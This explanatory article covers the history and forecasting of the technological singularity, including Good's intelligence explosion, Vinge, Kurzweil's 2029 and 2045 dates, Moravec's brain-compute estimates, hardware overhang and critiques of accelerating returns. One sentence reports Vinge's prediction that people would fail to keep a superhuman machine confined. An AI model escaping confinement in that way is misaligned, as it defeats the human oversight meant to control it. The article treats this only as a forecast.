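# The technological singularity: when it might happen and how much computation it would require

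## What is meant by a technological singularity?

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machine-driven technological change is too fast for humans to follow or predict. In most accounts, engineers first build an artificial intelligence (AI) that can do intellectual work about as well as people can, which researchers call human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). These machines then do the research that produces better AI systems, a process called recursive self-improvement. If this makes AI progress accelerate sharply, the result is an intelligence explosion, which may lead to superintelligence, an intellect far above the best human minds in practically every field. Each of these steps could happen without the next, so a forecast of human-level AI by a given year is not a forecast of a singularity.

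### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

Mathematicians use the word singularity for a point where a function has no finite value, as 1/x has none at zero. The word's earliest known use for human history is in *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958), an obituary of one of the founders of computing by his friend, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human life could not go on in its familiar form. Later writers presented this as a quotation from von Neumann, but Ulam was only summarizing the conversation, and his summary does not mention intelligent machines.

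The idea of a technological singularity is older than the term. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it to the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the doubling rate of coal extraction. Adams later extended the law to human thought and predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

The British statistician Irving John Good brought machine intelligence into the idea. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would fall far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". Good also answered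 the joking objection that nobody needs a machine with human intelligence because people already make brains by the usual method. He thought it fairly probable that if engineers could build a machine of ordinary human ability, double the money would buy an ultraintelligent one. That factor of two is a conjecture, but it matters because it implies that human-level AI and the start of the explosion would be close together. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not to arrive within the twentieth century and expected it to "transform society in an unimaginable way".

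Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, connected the term "singularity" with the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, an essay for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) argued that the decisive event would be the creation of any intelligence greater than human. It might arise in computers alone, in large networks together with their users, in people working through very close interfaces with computers, or in people with biologically improved brains. Vinge thought people would then have to discard their models of the world. He said he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He also distinguished his idea from von Neumann's, which he thought concerned ordinary progress. Without superhuman minds, he thought, the world would get an excess of new technology that it never properly absorbed.

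The inventor Ray Kurzweil wrote the best-known book on the subject, *The Singularity Is Near*. Its opening chapter, *The Six Epochs* (Kurzweil, 2005), describes the Singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. Kurzweil based this on his law of accelerating returns, the claim that technologies improve exponentially and that successive technologies sustain the trend. Fisher and Severini describe the mechanism as a cascade of S-curves, in which each technology grows fast and then levels off, and the next one takes over and grows faster than the last. Kurzweil placed the Singularity in the mid-2040s and expected people to merge with their machines instead of falling behind them.

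### One word for a runaway, a limit to prediction and a steady trend

By 2007 the word "singularity" covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sorted its users into schools of thought in a post on the institute's blog (Yudkowsky, 2007). He described a core claim and a much bolder strong claim for each school.

Good's school, in which Yudkowsky placed himself, expects a runaway increase in intelligence. Its core claim is that minds smarter than ours would be better at making still smarter minds. In the strong version, each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and the process produces superintelligence before reaching any physical limit.

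Vinge's school concerns the limits of prediction. Its core claim is that smarter-than-human minds will make the future far stranger than most science fiction. Its strong claim is that predicting what such a mind would do requires being equally smart, just as predicting the moves of the chess computer Deep Blue requires playing at its level.

Kurzweil and others who share his view see the singularity as the result of steady technological progress. They think each advance speeds up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. In the strong version of this view, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict fairly precisely when AI will arrive.

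Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another, while the strong claims tend to conflict. His example was Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years. Anyone who extends that trend past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict the world of 2099 assumes that the AI will neither speed up the trend nor do anything unforeseeable. Kurzweil made such a prediction when he wrote that by the end of the century nonbiological intelligence would be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than unaided human intelligence.

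An event can be a singularity in one sense without being one in the others. If AI passes human ability around the middle of the century and keeps improving at a constant rate, daily life could change beyond recognition even though forecasters get each decade's inventions roughly right. That would be a singularity in Kurzweil's sense, but AI progress would not have accelerated and the future would have remained predictable. If an AI system improves itself for six months, far surpasses every human mathematician, engineer and writer, and then stops for lack of chips, Good's explosion will have happened. Society could still be much the same if the system's owners use it only to prove theorems. If biologists raise human intelligence by small steps over several centuries, until nobody alive today could follow what people do or why, Vinge's condition will hold even though no machine has improved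 itself. Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, and Elon Musk claimed in July 2026 that the singularity had arrived, but nobody can check that claim without first choosing among these meanings.

Vinge's strong claim is the hardest of the three to defend, because people can sometimes predict an outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it. A weak chess player cannot name Deep Blue's next move but can say with confidence who will win. Vinge himself predicted a fair amount about what would happen after the singularity, including that people would fail to keep a superhuman machine confined. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) were already debating the claim with him on an email list, in a discussion that opened by asking whether humans could understand their successors. The claim is also of little use for forecasting when the singularity will happen, since it concerns only what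 people will be able to know afterwards.

### Exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity

The mathematical sense of the word still matters because it distinguishes two kinds of growth that can look alike at first. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in each equal period. Kurzweil illustrates it with a lake on which the lily pads double every few days. When they cover less than one percent of the water, seven more doublings, a factor of 128, are enough to cover all of it. The formula for exponential growth still gives a finite number for every date. In a finite-time singularity, each doubling takes less time than the last, and the formula reaches infinity on a definite date.

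The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, recounts a toy example that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In it, computing speed doubles every two years until AI systems take over the engineering work behind the doublings. Their first doubling also takes two years, but they then run twice as fast, so the next takes one year and the one after that six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … sums to 4, so infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The table compares this case with ordinary exponential growth from the same starting point.

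| Years elapsed | Speed if every doubling takes two years | Speed if each doubling takes half as long as the last |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.8 | 4 |
| 3.5 | 3.4 | 8 |
| 3.75 | 3.7 | 16 |
| 3.996 | 4.0 | about 1,000 |
| 4 | 4 | no finite value |
| 20 | 1,024 | no value |

The columns agree exactly at year two, so someone who had measured only at the start and at year two could not tell which kind of growth was under way. A quantity A grows exponentially when its rate of change is proportional to A. The numbers in the last column lie on the hyperbola A = 4/(4 − t), where t is the time in years. On this curve, A's rate of change is A²/4, which is proportional to the square of A. Whenever the rate of change is proportional to a power of A greater than one, the formula goes to infinity at a finite date.

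Some curves also grow faster than any exponential without ever reaching infinity. Kurzweil, the writer most closely associated with the technological singularity, preferred one of these, so he did not expect a mathematical singularity. Ord notes that Kurzweil found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge. In Kurzweil's 2005 book, too, the growth rates stay finite, though the growth looks vertical to people who have not enhanced themselves.

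People who build models containing a singularity do not seem to expect a literal infinity either, and Ord is not sure that anyone in the field does. Modellers treat the infinity much as physicists do, as a sign that the formula must stop fitting before the date when it gives an infinite value, and that something it leaves out will take over. The formula may still be a good one until then. If the ability of AI systems rises a millionfold before levelling off, a hyperbola that fits most of the rise explains something about it, even though it fails at the top. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) makes the same argument, citing a 1996 model of world population that described growth precisely over a limited interval.

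According to *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024), authors in Big History, a field that treats the cosmos, life and civilisation as one story, often read a computed singularity as a sign of a coming transition, while others take it to show only that rapid growth cannot last in a finite system. The evidence favours the second, more cautious reading. Versions of the growth models that advance in discrete steps, as real systems typically do, have no singularity. One apparent success, a singularity in GDP per head calculated for 2005, fell close to the 2008 financial crisis essentially by coincidence.

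### How to measure computation

Many forecasts that give a date for the singularity start from computing power, measured in FLOP and FLOP/s. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A machine that runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (a one followed by fifteen zeros) performs about 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day.

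Vinge described a 1992 workshop at which some participants thought the human brain was at most about a thousand times as powerful as the largest computers of the day. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could make the brain as much as ten billion times as powerful as those computers. If computers double in power every two years, they would close a thousandfold gap in about 20 years and a ten-billionfold gap in about 66.

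The cost of a computation depends on price-performance, the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys. Good guessed that simulating all the neurons in a brain might cost a hundred billion dollars, at ten dollars per artificial neuron, and he doubted that anyone would put up even a small part of that. If price-performance doubled every two years, the same simulation would cost about a hundred million dollars after two decades, which a single company could afford.

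Modern AI systems need computation both for training and for running. Developers train a model by passing large amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers until its output improves. The total number of operations this takes, in FLOP, is the training compute. Running the trained model means computing an answer from an input, and the relevant figure is the FLOP/s needed to answer at a useful speed. In an invented example, a model might need 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to run at human speed and 10²⁴ FLOP to train. One machine of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s could run it but would need about 32 years to train it. A thousand such machines could train it in twelve days and then run a thousand copies. A forecaster who compares a computer with a brain is therefore estimating when a human-level program could run, which may be well before anyone can afford to train one. Once someone has trained one, though, a large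 workforce of copies is available almost immediately.

### The chain of claims behind a date

Any predicted date for the singularity assumes that several conditions will be met by then, and Vinge's essay touches on all of them. One is enough hardware, at a price somebody will pay. Vinge based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computers. Another is software that makes the hardware intelligent. He expected many false starts in developing it, and inferred that thinking machines would probably appear only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain. These two conditions are enough for human-level AI.

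An intelligence explosion requires better AI to speed up the development of even better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes three areas where this feedback could occur: AI software, chip technology, and chip production. The software loop has the shortest delay, since one cycle takes about as long as training a new model. The chip production loop has the longest delay, far longer than software's, because it requires building new factories. Kurzweil's version of the singularity requires only that the general trend of technology keep sustaining itself.

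The last requirement is that no limit stops the process early. Vinge imagined chips becoming so complex that engineers could not automate their design. Hardware progress would then level off, leaving the world with very powerful machines that never wake up. Fisher and Severini report that the philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related point in 2009. He said that present trends must continue and superintelligence must be technically feasible, and he considered both likely but neither guaranteed.

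A forecaster who gives each of these four claims an 80 percent chance of holding by the date, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all four together only a 41 percent chance. The date also depends on the slowest part. If the hardware is ready in 2030 but the software takes until 2060, the singularity cannot happen before 2060.

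## How did Moravec and Kurzweil derive dates from computer hardware?

The best-known dates for human-level AI and the singularity come from comparing computers with the brain. A forecaster estimates how many operations per second would match a human brain, plots how many a fixed sum of money bought in past years, and extends the curve to find the year it reaches the brain estimate. The roboticist Hans Moravec used this method from the 1970s on, and Ray Kurzweil later used some of his figures. The method gives only the year when hardware that powerful becomes affordable. Moravec and Kurzweil each had to add an assumption about software to predict a date for human-level AI, and Kurzweil added another to predict one for the singularity.

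### Moravec's retina calculation

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. Its function is well understood, and programmers had already written software that does a similar job for robots. He measured computing power in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. An instruction is one basic step of a processor, such as adding two numbers, so one MIPS is roughly comparable to 10⁶ FLOP/s.

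The optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each carries a signal about edges and movement in its own patch of the image. The retina processes about ten images per second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one detection, so matching the retina takes 10⁶ × 10 × 100 = 10⁹ instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. If the rest of the brain does as much computing per unit of volume as the retina, matching the whole brain takes 10⁹ × 10⁵ = 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

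In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, Moravec had multiplied the same retina figure by only 10,000, which gave 10¹³ for the brain. In *The Universal Robot* he compared the retina to a Cray 2, then one of the world's leading supercomputers, and the brain to ten thousand of them. He later explained that he had first scaled up by the number of neurons and then switched to volume, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 10⁸ for the retina and 10¹¹ for the brain, would give a multiplier of 1,000 and a total of 10¹². The retina alone cannot show whether to scale by neurons or volume, and the choice can change the answer a hundredfold.

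Moravec thought computer chess supported his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used special chips that did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about a thirtieth of that estimate. Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But Moravec had no separate measurement of that fraction. The same reasoning would have given a brain estimate of 10¹³ instructions per second if the fraction were one third, or 10¹⁶ if it were one three-thousandth.

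The estimate also depends on very efficient programs. It allows only about 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which Moravec thought was probably too few to simulate a real one. He assumed that programmers would instead imitate what groups of about a thousand neurons do together. Later estimates of the brain's computing power differ mainly in how much of the detail of individual neurons they treat as important.

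### Why Moravec's date moved

In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec described how his expectations had changed over thirty years. In the early 1970s he found that his laboratory's mainframe was far too slow to run even simple stereo vision in real time. His adviser John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, believed existing computers were fast enough and only theoretical breakthroughs were missing. Moravec disagreed and began estimating how much computing power a machine would need.

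| When Moravec made the estimate | Operations per second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | When it would be available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with funding like that of the weapons laboratories | About 20 years later |
| 1988 | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
| 1998 | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | The 2020s |

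Moravec's date moved back forty years because he stopped expecting anyone to pay for a project on the scale of the Apollo programme and because he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power from 10¹² to 10¹⁴, not because hardware improved slowly. In 1974 he had noted that the cost of a transistor was falling a hundredfold per decade. At that rate, hardware costing a few billion dollars would cost $1,000 after a little over thirty years. The higher brain estimate adds another ten. Counting those forty-odd years from 1984 gives the mid-2020s, in line with his 1998 forecast.

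By 1998 Moravec had an economic reason for using the $1,000 price. The largest supercomputers would be powerful enough within about a decade, but he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to do what any person can do. Human-like machines would make sense only when they cost less than people. This part of his reasoning no longer holds, because developers now train AI systems on machines that cost far more than twenty million dollars and spread the expense over millions of users. Moravec partly anticipated this, since he expected manufacturers to train robots' programs on large computers at the factory and then copy them into many cheaper machines.

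Moravec also needed a rate of growth for his forecast. He found that computer capacity had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and about every 12 months in the late 1990s. In *Rise of the Robots* he mentioned an Apple laptop from about the end of that decade that performed over 500 MIPS and cost $1,600. A machine of 10¹⁴ instructions per second was then between 17 and 18 doublings away. It would arrive around 2017 if capacity doubled every year, around 2025 if it doubled every 18 months and around 2034 if it doubled every two years. Moravec dated human-level intelligence separately from the hardware, and expected robots with such computers to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

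Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, made a similar calculation and argued that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century. His range for the brain, as given in *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, was 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ instructions per second. The low end follows Moravec's retina method, and the high end assumes that programmers must simulate every neuron separately. Bostrom also used the fastest supercomputer available, which ran about 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second at the end of 1997, instead of a home computer. With a doubling every 18 months, supercomputers would reach the low figure in early 2007 and the high one at the end of 2021. The main attraction of the method is that a thousandfold uncertainty about the brain changes the date by only 15 years.

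### Kurzweil's dates for human-level AI

Kurzweil compared several estimates of the whole brain's computing power, each scaled up from one part of it. Moravec's estimate from the retina and another from a model of how people locate sounds were both about 10¹⁴ calculations per second, while one from a simulation of part of the cerebellum was 10¹⁵. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil adopted 10¹⁶ as a cautious figure for matching what all the brain's regions do.

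Copying a particular person, including their memories and character, would take more computation. In the book's appendix, *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), Kurzweil multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 10³ connections each, 10² signals per second on each connection and 10³ calculations per signal. The result is 10¹⁹ calculations per second, a thousand times what matching the brain's functions would take.

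He expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ calculations per second by about 2020, although his chart pointed to 2025. He reached the earlier date by counting on special-purpose chips and the use of idle computers over the internet. The appendix, which fits a formula to past prices, gives 2023. He allowed about another decade for software, so he expected the hardware and software to be ready by the end of the 2020s.

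Kurzweil's usual date for human-level AI is 2029, but he has applied it to different achievements. In the book, he predicted that a computer would pass the Turing test by that year. In this test, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine and tries to identify the machine. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he has also said more than once that AI will match people at every human activity by 2029. That standard is much harder to meet, because a machine could imitate a person in conversation without being able to run a laboratory or repair a roof.

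### How Kurzweil arrived at 2045

Kurzweil expected the singularity to follow human-level AI, once machines at that level redesigned themselves. He got the year 2045 by multiplying the computing power a dollar buys by the amount the world spends on computers, not by calculating how fast those machines would improve.

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs Kurzweil's calculation from his book. He estimated that all living human brains together perform 10²⁶ calculations per second, based on ten billion brains at 10¹⁶ each. He took yearly spending on computation to be $10¹², so the computing power produced in a year is a billion times what $1,000 buys.

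| | Early 2030s | Mid-2040s |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations per second that $1,000 buys | 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ |
| Computing power produced in a year | 10²⁶ | 10³⁵ |
| Multiple of all human brains | 1 | 1 billion |

The figures for the early 2030s are the low end of Kurzweil's range, which went up to 10²⁹ calculations per second of new computing capacity a year. He thought this would not yet expand human intelligence enough to count as a singularity, but that a billionfold increase would.

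The multiplication is correct, but the figure of 10²⁶ for $1,000 does not fit the curve in Kurzweil's own appendix. He argued there that knowledge and computing power increase each other, which makes both grow exponentially, and that spending on computers also grows exponentially, which makes the growth rate itself rise. If S is the number of calculations per second that $1,000 buys, his formula is

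log₁₀ S = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11.

This projection reaches 10²⁶ around 2049. For 2045 it gives about 2.4 × 10²⁴, which is roughly forty times too low. Kurzweil usually quoted a doubling every year, which, starting from 10¹⁶ in 2020, gives about 3 × 10²³ in 2045, three hundred times too low.

A more serious problem, according to AI Impacts, is that Kurzweil gave no clear reason for choosing a billion. If factories produce machines equal to all of humanity's brainpower every year in the early 2030s, it is unclear why that would not already transform society. The choice greatly affects the date. With the appendix formula and the same yearly spending, each year's new machines match all human brains in 2026, exceed them a thousandfold in 2034, and reach a billionfold in 2049. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compared the brains alive at one time with a single year's production of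 computers, when he should have counted all the computers in use. That error matters little because most computers last only a few years.

### Prices so far, and the pace that 2045 requires

Moravec's writings include enough prices to check Kurzweil's curve against real machines. For 2026, the table uses the approximate peak speed of a consumer graphics card that costs one or two thousand dollars.

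| Year | Machine | Operations per second for $1,000 | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1985 | Sun-3 workstation, $10,000 | 10⁵ | 10⁶ |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer, $1,000 | 10⁶ | 10⁷ |
| About 1999 | Apple laptop, $1,600 | 3 × 10⁸ | 1.4 × 10⁹ |
| 2004 | Virginia Tech's cluster of 1,100 Macintoshes, $6 million | 1.7 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10¹⁰ |
| 2026 | Consumer graphics card | About 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁷ |

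These machines were not always the best value on the market, and the kinds of operation differ, so a tenfold gap means little, though a thousandfold gap means more. Graphics cards run several times faster on the less precise arithmetic that AI programs use, but that closes only a small part of a thousandfold gap. Between 1990 and 2026 the figures in the table rose by a factor of 10⁸, or one doubling about every 16 months.

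Kurzweil's recollections suggest a similar rate for the past. In the Computer History Museum's *Ray Kurzweil Interview* (2009), he said that a dollar bought a billion times more computation than when he was a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about forty years earlier. That is 30 doublings, or one every 16 months. He then predicted another billionfold gain in 25 years, which requires a doubling every ten months. Prices instead kept improving at about the old rate.

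If $1,000 buys 10¹⁴ operations per second now, reaching 10²⁶ by 2045 would take 40 doublings in about 19 years, or one every five to six months. Starting from 10¹⁵, to allow for the less precise arithmetic, the required doubling time is still only about six months. At the rate since 1990, one doubling every 16 months, 40 doublings would take 53 years and end around 2080. Spending more would not help much, since a tenfold larger budget replaces only about three doublings. $1,000 will therefore not buy 10²⁶ operations per second by 2045 unless some new kind of hardware improves about three times as fast as computers have since 1990. A singularity could still happen in 2045, because it does not require reaching Kurzweil's billionfold threshold.

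Moravec's hardware forecasts have done much better. In *Mind Children* he expected a $10 million supercomputer to reach 10¹³ operations per second before 2010, and Virginia Tech passed that speed in 2004 for $6 million. He later forecast 10¹⁴ in a home computer before 2030, and a good graphics card now provides roughly that, but only for work it can split into many parallel pieces. Kurzweil expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁶ around 2010, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. He also expected $1,000 to buy 10¹⁶ by 2020, but it still buys only about a hundredth of that. If the speed that $1,000 buys doubles every 16 months, it will reach 10¹⁶ around 2035.

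In an earlier article, *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence*, Kurzweil expected a personal neural computer to match the brain in 2012. He assumed that the number of processing elements and the speed of each would both double every 18 months, so their combined power would quadruple in that time. In 2010 he put the accuracy of his predictions at 86 percent, but *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates are much lower.

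### Does intelligent software follow from fast hardware?

All these dates assume that software will arrive soon after the hardware, and critics usually dispute that assumption. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, reduced the argument to the premises that computers more powerful than the brain will be cheap within several decades, and that somebody will then probably write software for human-level AI within two more decades. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier and the psychologist Steven Pinker are among those who object that people could have enough processing power and still not know how to write an intelligent program.

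Many AI researchers laughed at forecasts of a few decades and thought a few centuries more likely, since fifty years of work had produced machines that barely matched insects. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years their computers had not improved. Between 1960 and 1990 general computing power grew a hundred-thousandfold, but AI programs kept running at about 1 MIPS. Laboratories began with some of the world's largest computers, but as funding shrank and research groups multiplied, they bought cheaper machines of about the same speed. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled yearly, and reached 500 MIPS by 1998. In those years programs recognized speech and drove cars across the country, and one proved a mathematical conjecture that had been open for sixty years.

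For Moravec, chess was close to a control case, because chess programmers had fast machines throughout the freeze. Computer companies sponsored computer chess for the publicity. In forty years, chess programs went from playing dreadfully to beating the world champion. Moravec credited a few good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of moves the machines could examine. He also explained how speed can partly replace programming skill. Programmers working at 10 MIPS had to hand-design the features a program used to recognize printed letters, but above 100 MIPS the program could learn them from examples.

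Kurzweil conceded more to the critics, writing that enough hardware is "necessary but not sufficient". He expected the software to come from studying the brain, and thought brain-scanning tools and brain models were improving exponentially. AI Impacts objects that he never showed how many years this would take, so his argument does not establish that the software would be ready by 2029.

In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg (2010) reported that he and Shulman had found only a weak link between hardware and performance in many areas. Faster computers had clearly helped in chess, computer vision and text processing, but better software often brought larger gains. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. The freeze that Moravec described explains part of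 this gap, but it had ended twenty years before Sandberg wrote.

Events since then have supported Moravec's argument that slow hardware was holding back much of the software. The machine-learning researcher Tim Dettmers (2015) gives the example of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units loosely modelled on neurons. He writes that researchers had sound ideas for it in the 1990s, but their computers were too slow to use them. Progress became rapid once they switched to graphics processors. This example does not show that every missing idea will be found within a decade or two of the machines that could run it.

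### Why late software could bring a more sudden change

Shulman and Sandberg also concluded that slow progress in software could make an intelligence explosion more sudden. If good software comes early, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, leaving little computing power to run more copies. At first, the explosion could go only as fast as hardware grows. If the software comes late, computers will have become much more powerful than the AI needs, a surplus Shulman and Sandberg call a hardware overhang. The developers could then run a huge number of copies at once, or run a few very fast.

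Suppose that an AI needs 10¹⁶ operations per second and that the best-funded laboratory has a computer that performs 10¹⁷, enough for ten copies. If researchers discover how to build the AI only twenty years later, and computing power has doubled every two years, the same budget will pay for about ten thousand copies from the first day. Sandberg thought such a late breakthrough would also be hard to foresee, because it would follow many years of disappointing results. Society would be unprepared, and the developers would have little time to make the systems safe.

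He concluded that it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and smooth. This conclusion assumes that the missing software arrives more or less all at once. If it arrives as hundreds of small improvements over decades, each making machines somewhat more useful, companies will use the spare hardware along the way and no great surplus will build up.

The computers that train a current AI system can run a great many copies of it as soon as training ends, so the gradual start that Shulman and Sandberg expected from early software is also doubtful for such systems.

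## Has technological progress as a whole been accelerating?

Kurzweil expects a singularity because he thinks technological progress as a whole has been accelerating for as long as technology has existed. If he is right, the singularity would continue a long-running trend; otherwise, forecasters need a specific reason to expect AI to break with recent history. The record is mixed. Economic growth was far faster in the twentieth century than in any earlier age, but US productivity has mostly grown more slowly since about 1970 than in the decades before.

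### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argued that progress must accelerate because people use the best methods of one stage to create the next, which makes the rate of progress grow exponentially. He also argued that, as with computers, success attracts more investment, and a new method takes over when an old one reaches its limit. He treated biological evolution as an earlier stage of the same process.

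His best evidence comes from computing. He plotted the speed per thousand dollars of 49 calculators and computers, spanning five successive kinds of technology from the machines of the 1890 US census to the personal computer. The doubling time fell from three years before 1950 to two years by the mid-1960s and one year by 2001. Prices from 1990 to 2026 imply one doubling about every 16 months, so that acceleration has since stopped.

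Kurzweil claimed that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years. He calculated that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the year-2000 rate, including a full century's worth in its first 25 years. He seems to have counted each decade at the rate reached by its end, because 10 × (2 + 4 + 8 + … + 1,024) is about 20,000. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the century brings about 15,000 years of progress, and its first 25 years bring 67 years' worth.

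Checking such a claim requires a way to measure progress. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil used milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer. He plotted how long ago each one happened against the number of years until the next. Both axes are logarithmic, so each step along them multiplies the number of years by ten. Agriculture is about 10,000 years old, and the wheel followed it after several thousand years. The telephone is about 150 years old, and the computer followed it after several decades. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps get shorter towards the present.

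### Objections to the chart of milestones

The biologist PZ Myers objected that Kurzweil had picked the events arbitrarily. The chart counts the first mammals, the first primates and the first humans as innovations, but these are only the branching points that lead to one species. Someone who traced the ancestry of cows could find similar branching points, and for most of the chart they would come about as quickly as the human ones.

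Kurzweil replied by plotting 15 lists that other people had drawn up, including one by the astronomer Carl Sagan and one from the Encyclopædia Britannica. These also fell close to a straight line. This answers the suspicion that Kurzweil chose events to fit his theory, but the 15 lists could still share a bias. The people who compiled them all lived in the twentieth century and knew far more about the last hundred years than about any century of the Stone Age. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has suggested that the way people remember recent and distant events may make progress seem to accelerate when it does not.

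Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, an essay on his blog The Technium, that a chart of this kind points to a singularity at the moment somebody draws it. If Benjamin Franklin had drawn one in 1800, he could have concluded that the singularity was happening then. For example, suppose a historian picks one event from a million years ago, one from 100,000 years ago, one from 10,000, and so on down to ten. The gaps between events are 900,000 years, 90,000, 9,000 and so on, and the points lie exactly on a straight line, whatever the events were.

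Kurzweil's chart ended about thirty years before he published it. Kevin Drum, in Washington Monthly's *the singularity* (2005), extended the line to the month he was writing and found that inventions as important as the computer should by then have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil's chart also could not have distinguished a singularity in 2045 from one in 2005. If the gaps between events were shrinking in proportion to the time left before 2045, the line would flatten noticeably only for events less than about forty years old, and the chart contained almost none.

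Theodore Modis, a physicist who makes forecasts with growth curves, took the milestones seriously but disputed the shape of the curve. He thinks Kurzweil mistook the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. A standard S-curve is only 1 percent below the exponential when it has reached 1 percent of its ceiling, and 50 percent below when it has reached half. Someone with rough data from the early part therefore cannot tell which curve growth is following. Kurzweil accepts that single technologies follow S-curves, but his argument relies on a new S-curve always starting when the last levels off. This has happened several times in computing but not in passenger aircraft, which fly no faster today than in the 1960s.

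In a 2021 article, Modis tested the exponential trend by counting recent milestones. The trend implied that the previous twenty years should have produced five milestones as important as the transistor, nuclear energy or the internet, and he found none. If five were expected on average, the probability of seeing none by chance would be less than 1%. But Modis had to judge which recent events were important enough, and such judgements need hindsight. He wrote a year before ChatGPT was released, and a historian in 2050 may well count the AI systems of this period as milestones. His count therefore has the same weakness as Kurzweil's chart. Population, output and patents make a fairer test, because governments have counted them without regard to what later seemed important.

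### The population formula that pointed to 13 November 2026

The most striking case of accelerating growth is the size of the human population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot fitted a hyperbola to estimates covering two thousand years. As Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, recall, the curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. If t is the year, the formula for the number of people is

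N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 0.8 | About 1.0 |
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| 13 November 2026 | No finite value | About 8.3 |

The economist Michael Kremer explained in 1993 why such a formula could fit for so long. In his model, each person has some chance of inventing something, and everybody can use an invention once it exists, so a population twice as large improves its technology twice as fast. Until recently, better technology produced more food, which supported more people at about the same standard of living. The population's growth rate was therefore proportional to its size. In von Foerster's formula, a population of 300 million grows by about 0.16 percent a year, and one of 3 billion by about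 1.6 percent. If N is the population and k is a constant, then dN/dt = kN², whose solution is a hyperbola.

Kremer found that the population growth rate rose roughly in line with population over most of a million years. He also compared regions that rising seas had cut off from one another at the end of the last ice age. Around 1500, the Old World, with the most land and people, had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, Australia and Tasmania. The inhabitants of tiny Flinders Island had died out. This fits the model, but five regions is a very small sample, and they differed in crops, animals and climate as well as in size. The ancient population figures are also rough estimates.

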